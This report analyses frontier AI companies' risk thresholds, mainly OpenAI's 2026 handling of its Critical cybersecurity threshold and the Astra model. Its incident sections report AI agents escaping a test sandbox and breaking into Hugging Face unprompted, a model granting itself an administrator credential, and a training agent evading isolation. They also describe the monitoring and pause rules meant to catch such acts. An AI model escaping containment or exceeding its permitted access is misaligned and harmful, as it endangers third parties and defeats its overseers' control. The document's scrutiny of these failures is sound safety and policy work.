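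Other companies also measure themselves against their rivals. Stelling and colleagues found that version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, from September 2025, lets the company consider how little risk a model adds compared with competitors' models, unlike the previous version. Meta's threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model no more dangerous than one already available would not reach it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defends this kind of flexibility, arguing that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage. The danger is that if one company lowers its safeguards because of a rival, a third can cite both to justify lowering its own.

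### Total risk and added risk

Under the marginal-risk standard in these clauses, a company assesses how much its model adds to the risk that other companies' models already create, rather than how much risk its model poses, as the older standard required. A company can correctly conclude that its model adds little risk even when the world faces a total risk that nobody would accept.

Suppose people would tolerate at most a 0.1% chance each year of a catastrophic attack. Five companies offer equally capable models with weak safeguards, and together these models raise the chance to 1%. An attacker needs only one model, so if one company withdraws its own, most attackers switch to another and the chance falls only to 0.98%. Each company can therefore say that its model adds 0.02 percentage points, a fifth of the tolerable limit, even though the total is ten times the limit. The five contributions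 add up to only 0.1 percentage points. No company counts the other 0.9 points, because removing them would require several companies to act together.

If all five companies adopted safeguards that stopped 95% of attackers, the chance would fall to 0.05%, well within the limit. If only one did, attackers would use the other four companies' models and the chance would remain near 0.98%. Anthropic is right that one company acting alone may achieve very little. But each company can make the same argument, and if all five forgo the safeguards as a result, the chance stays at 1%.

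Anthropic also claims that a careful developer may do good by staying in the race. In the example, a company that withdraws lowers the risk by 0.02 percentage points. If its safety research keeps the risk from the other four companies just 3% lower than it would otherwise be, the company makes the world slightly safer by staying. Nobody can measure an effect that small, and the company has a commercial reason to believe it exists.

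The argument is weaker for the first company to reach a dangerous capability, which adds nearly all the risk itself because no other such model is available. Anthropic accepts this and promises that, if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong case for safety. But the promise applies only if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, which will be hard to get when several companies are releasing similar models within months of one another.

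How much one company's safeguards reduce the total risk also depends on the type of danger. Attackers can switch from one company's chatbot to another's, but an AI system that sabotages its developer does so because of how that developer trained and supervised it. If each of five companies runs a separate 0.2% chance of such a disaster, the total is about 1%, and a company that eliminates its own risk cuts the total by about a fifth. A company may still be tempted to take the risk to keep up with competitors, but it can't claim that its own precautions would make no difference.

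Anthropic has put some checks on its use of the marginal argument. If it thinks the industry's total risk is high and proceeds partly because its own share is small, it must publish what it knows about its competitors' capabilities and safeguards, explain how the comparison affected its decision, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. It also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms. These disclosures would document the total risk without reducing it.

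Principle 21 is about the risks posed by "AI systems" in general, so the natural measure is the total risk from all of them. It doesn't divide the work of reducing that risk among companies, and no company has the authority to do so alone. Anthropic thinks the best solution is for outside bodies to decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether their arguments are good enough.

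### What the law counts as catastrophic

Governments have begun to set common definitions. In California's SB 53, a catastrophic risk is one that could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. New York's RAISE Act uses similar figures. Companies' own definitions vary widely:

| Definition | Deaths or injuries | Economic damage |
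|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 people | More than $1 billion |
| xAI, for misuse | More than 100 deaths | Over $1 billion |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands of people | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Anthropic, for new chemical and biological weapons | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse | No figure |

Anthropic uses a much higher standard for "catastrophic" than California does and addresses the state's definition in a separate document. An attack that killed 500 people would therefore count as catastrophic under California's definition but fall below the level of harm that OpenAI and Anthropic had in mind when they wrote their main policies.

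SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. The law's threshold for catastrophic damage is $1 billion, a thousand times the maximum fine for a violation. The companies' own statements of risk tolerance lack both a severity threshold and a maximum probability, and the law supplies only the first.

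The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, goes further towards principle 21 because companies following it have to decide whether a model's risk is acceptable. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company does this. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, takes account of its safeguards, and adds a safety margin. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI will not release the model until it has reduced the risk further. If the risk is acceptable, OpenAI records its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which they might no longer hold.

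This is close to what Stelling and colleagues found missing, and it concerns the risk from the model itself rather than the risk the model adds to what rivals have done. But OpenAI does not publish the level of risk it considers acceptable. Regulators can check that the company followed its procedure, and may disagree with its conclusion, but they cannot hold it to a stated limit.

European rules have also affected which dangers OpenAI covers. It dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025, but its governance framework includes harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections. According to Fortune, some members of the European Parliament had complained that a draft of the code made testing for such effects voluntary. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and still expects to rely mainly on monitoring after release.

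For weapons and cyberattacks, the lower legal definition of catastrophe has had less effect than one might expect. OpenAI's governance framework sorts models into three tiers, and its descriptions of the upper two closely follow the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical thresholds, which OpenAI wrote for harms that kill thousands of people. A model that helps criminals use well-known hacking methods belongs in the lowest tier, although such an attack on a large hospital network might kill more than 50 people.

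## What happened when a model reached OpenAI's highest threshold?

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. OpenAI had started to restrict work on Astra more than three weeks earlier, when it suspected the capability but had not confirmed it. But in July, other OpenAI models had broken into another company's systems. A rule about releasing models could not have prevented that break-in, because it happened during an internal test.

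### What OpenAI had promised to do

OpenAI's framework of April 2025 gives two ways for a model to reach the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. The first is to find and exploit zero-days "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems", with suitable tools but no human help. Zero-days are security flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about. The second is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets, from start to finish, given only a general goal. OpenAI feared that a single attacker with such a model could hack military or industrial systems, or OpenAI itself.

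As at its other Critical thresholds, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Read literally, this rule only requires OpenAI to write the standard before resuming development. But another rule requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk while development continues, so OpenAI must also meet the standard, and it decides for itself whether it has.

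Models that OpenAI only forecasts will reach Critical also need additional safeguards during development. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, though it had not promised to. The plan was sensible because it is easier to write a strict standard before a valuable model has to meet it.

### The July break-in

OpenAI (2026) disclosed the break-in on 21 July. It had been testing how well several models could carry out cyberattacks. AI agents, which are copies of a model that work through tasks by themselves, got out of their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 agents took part over two and a half days, according to a legal complaint described in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.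 OpenAI said the agents were trying to complete the tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI used only internally, about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI acknowledged that the models were "operating under reduced safeguards". Reduced safeguards are normal in capability testing, but the company has to run the test before it knows how dangerous the model is. If it contains the model as though it were High and the model turns out to be Critical, the test itself can cause the harm. It is safer to contain each model for the highest level it could plausibly have reached.

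OpenAI had underestimated what the escaped model could do and so did not monitor it, Constantin reported from a briefing by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Principle 19 warns against this kind of mistake, although OpenAI's wrong assumption was about a model that already existed. OpenAI later explained that it had focused its monitoring on internal deployments and large training runs, which it considered riskiest, and had not covered every run in which a model used tools.

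There had also been warning signs before the intrusion at Hugging Face. According to the summary of OpenAI's incident report in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), an internal service that the agents were misusing failed on 4 July, and OpenAI began to treat the problem as a security incident the next day.

In its defence, OpenAI said its later tests showed that the protections on its public products at the time would have prevented the break-in. It also replayed the agents' recorded activity through its newer monitoring system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after they escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. These results suggest that OpenAI could have stopped this attack, but they are weaker evidence that it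 could stop the next one, because OpenAI had already studied this attack when it ran the tests.

### Had a model already reached Critical?

Four days after the disclosure, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026), published in Fortune, reported that several AI safety experts thought the models might already be Critical. If so, OpenAI should have halted their development. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI said the internal model looked "awfully like" one that met the definition. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, thought the model was Critical on a plain reading of the framework, because it had worked independently over a weekend, tried different lines of attack and combined several zero-days. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the attack did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to say much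 more about how the threshold worked.

Johnson also saw how OpenAI could disagree. The definition requires zero-days "of all severity levels", and the flaws in the Hugging Face attack may not have included the most serious kind, which give an attacker deep control of a computer's operating system. The word "many" is also open to argument, since the definition doesn't specify a number of systems, and one company's systems are hardly many. The second route to Critical fits the July attack better, since the agents planned and carried it out without human direction, but OpenAI could argue that the strategy was not novel or that Hugging Face was not a hardened target. The definition also refers to what "a model" can do, without specifying whether hundreds of copies working together count.

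OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the threshold, and said it was conducting a thorough review with outside advisers. On 7 August it said it had assessed its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. In that statement, OpenAI did not name the research model that had driven most of the attack.

The framework's scope made such a model easy to miss. It covers models that OpenAI plans to release, as well as agents, including internal ones, that substantially extend what AI can do. OpenAI applies the framework to other models in development when its forecasts suggest a severe risk. A company that underestimates a model is therefore less likely to assess it and discover the mistake.

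Critics also doubted that OpenAI had met its obligations at High. A model rated High in cybersecurity needs safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. In February the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of skipping this step for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods, which it said the model had not demonstrated. In the framework, however, those words are in the description of the risk, and the requirement, in the next column, has no such condition. OpenAI's reading is possible, but the critics' reading is more natural. Johnson argued that the July models, which reportedly worked alone for days, clearly had long-range autonomy, so the requirement now applied even on OpenAI's reading.

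### Acting on a possibility

On 6 August, OpenAI concluded from several days of tests and expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. OpenAI announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and stressed that Astra had no part in the Hugging Face attack. However, Axios later reported that another internal model from Astra's family had created an administrator credential for itself in a separate test.

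OpenAI paused all internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. It also began monitoring Astra wherever the model acted as an agent, including in training and tests, and promised to have government agencies and safety organisations test it. OpenAI had taken precautions over unproven biological capabilities in 2025, but this time it interrupted the development of its most important model. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber risk.

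The framework required OpenAI to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). But the framework requires a "halt" for a Critical model, and some work on Astra continued. OpenAI could reconcile this with the text in two ways. It had not yet found that Astra was Critical, and a model that might become Critical needs extra safeguards rather than a halt. It could also claim that it had specified the necessary safeguards when it announced the stricter controls, which would end any halt at once. Both readings are defensible, but they allow OpenAI to take a model from first suspicion to public release without stopping all work on it, which few people who read the framework in 2025 would have expected.

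On 18 August OpenAI disclosed a larger slowdown. It had paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. In the new monitoring system, detectors examined a model's internal activity at every step and passed suspicious cases to more powerful AI investigators. If the system reported a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

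This monitoring required about 20 units of computing power for every 100 that a monitored model used. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's head of safety research, said the company was "very far from everything running back to normal". In Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, she explained that researchers could not resume their work until it met the new requirements, however long that took.

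### Threshold or accident

It is tempting to credit the Critical threshold with the whole slowdown, but OpenAI gave different reasons for different measures:

| Measure | Main reason OpenAI gave |
|---|---|
| Stopping research runs in which models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet | The Hugging Face attack |
| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning | The Hugging Face attack |
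| Pausing Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules | Astra might be Critical |
| Monitoring all use of tools by Astra | Astra might be Critical |
| Holding back the largest training run until 28 August | Need for safer training conditions and more evidence of alignment |
| Limiting access to Astra's strongest cyber abilities | Astra was Critical |

The two-week pause, the most dramatic measure, therefore followed from the accident. The measures OpenAI linked to the threshold were narrower but still burdensome. OpenAI resisted the idea that it was only responding to the break-in and told reporters it was tightening standards because models were becoming more capable, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*.

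Both things happened within a few weeks, so nobody can tell how OpenAI would have treated Astra if its agents had not just attacked another company. The case shows that a company can act on a capability it has not proved, even when this puts it at some disadvantage, but not that the threshold would have led OpenAI to act without a public scandal, or that OpenAI would accept a year's delay. Astra's release began on 3 September, only 27 days after the first announcement about it. OpenAI had set no launch date from which to measure the delay.

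In August, The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* doubted that the pause would survive commercial pressure and noted that it had no outside referee. Anthropic, OpenAI's largest rival, said instead that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might call for such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That claim warrants some caution, because Anthropic had also found evidence that its models had breached real systems during tests.

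### The decision to release Astra

By 1 September OpenAI had stronger evidence. Astra had scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Some of the answers might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two zero-days it discovered during the test. In expert-led assessments, it found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and in an operating system, and combined them into working attacks. One of these attacks gave it full control of the operating system, which is close to the kind of severe attack Johnson had thought the definition might require.

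Two products are still not obviously "many" critical systems. OpenAI evidently did not wait for proof that the model met every part of its definition, and the principle of Capability caution supports that choice. But OpenAI could have used the same flexibility in July to classify the research model as Critical, and its critics could not make it do so.

In the same announcement, OpenAI judged that Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. It said the safeguards had to robustly prevent attackers from using Astra to exploit unknown flaws in critical systems or attack well-defended targets, and quickly detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself. This is a standard of a kind, but OpenAI published it together with its verdict that Astra had met it, and gave no figure for "robustly" or "quickly".

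When testers used jailbreaks to ask for forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an 8.5% chance of getting past the model, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would succeed at least once about 59% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other defences against persistent attackers, including classifiers and monitoring across conversations. We can't tell from the refusal rate alone whether these defences together are strong enough for a Critical model.

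OpenAI also based a test on the July attack, giving models extremely difficult hacking tasks to see whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. This is encouraging evidence about the behaviour that had caused the harm, but it cannot rule out rare failures. Even 100 tests with no attempts would be compatible with a true rate of about 3%, and at that rate agents that carry out millions of tasks would produce many failures.

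Most customers would get Astra with restrictions on hacking. Only a small group of testers would get its most advanced cyber abilities at first, followed by more security specialists who defend systems. Fortune (2026) described this as a change in OpenAI's launch strategy. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security. Limiting the dangerous ability more strictly than the rest of the model is proportionate in the sense of principle 21, and it kept most of the benefits. But it relies on the restrictions working, since most customers are using a version of the same model.

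OpenAI had restarted its large training run on 28 August, saying the new safety and security requirements were in place. On 20 September an agent in training got around its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work. Under the August rule for the most serious alerts, staff should have paused it after 30 minutes unless they could show the alert was false. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent barriers. It has since built a central control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction.

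The containment failed again less than a month after OpenAI judged it adequate, but the monitoring caught the failure early. OpenAI seems right to rely on several layers of safeguards, so that one can fail without disaster. This also shows why a company shouldn't treat its first Critical standard as final.

### The rules OpenAI has yet to rewrite

On 18 August OpenAI said it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to cover training and release together and to fit the more capable models it expected. Two weeks later, when it designated Astra, OpenAI still linked to the April 2025 version. It does not appear to have published a replacement by the start of December.

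The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration and said it was working on a framework to "codify these practices". In November it described a safety review before each move from research to internal use and from internal use to release. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access, and it had held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, to allow more time to meet its safety standards.

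These changes address the main weakness exposed in July because they apply while OpenAI is still training and testing a model. OpenAI also learned from real failures, which it could not do when it wrote the 2025 framework. But until it publishes the new framework, outsiders cannot tell which practices are firm commitments or what will happen when the next model reaches Critical. A company that rewrites a rule while a valuable model is subject to it also has a reason to choose terms the model can meet.

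In November, OpenAI gave four outside organisations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) what it called "deep access" to its models and internal systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. The evaluators may find failures the company missed, although OpenAI chose them and agreed the terms of their access.

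California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He called the July attack "entirely foreseeable" because the company had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He described the attack as one of 80 known incidents, which are cases of lost control that OpenAI reported to his office, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, an OpenAI spokesperson replied that the lawsuit singled out the company over a problem every major AI developer had identified, and that OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to address it. No court has ruled on the claims.

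The state brings its two claims under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws, so a judge could rule against OpenAI without deciding whether any model was Critical. The state wants court orders as well as money, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation would matter little to a company of OpenAI's size.

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have since called for industry-wide thresholds. Companies would have to prove their safeguards are adequate each time their models are about to pass an agreed level, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Altman and Brockman favour setting the levels using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, combined with other tests. A general measure could catch a capable model that nobody had thought to test for hacking. But Pachocki admits that perplexity is hard to compare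 between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, so it would be a poor replacement for tests of particular dangers. Altman and Brockman left open how to enforce the thresholds and what part governments would play.
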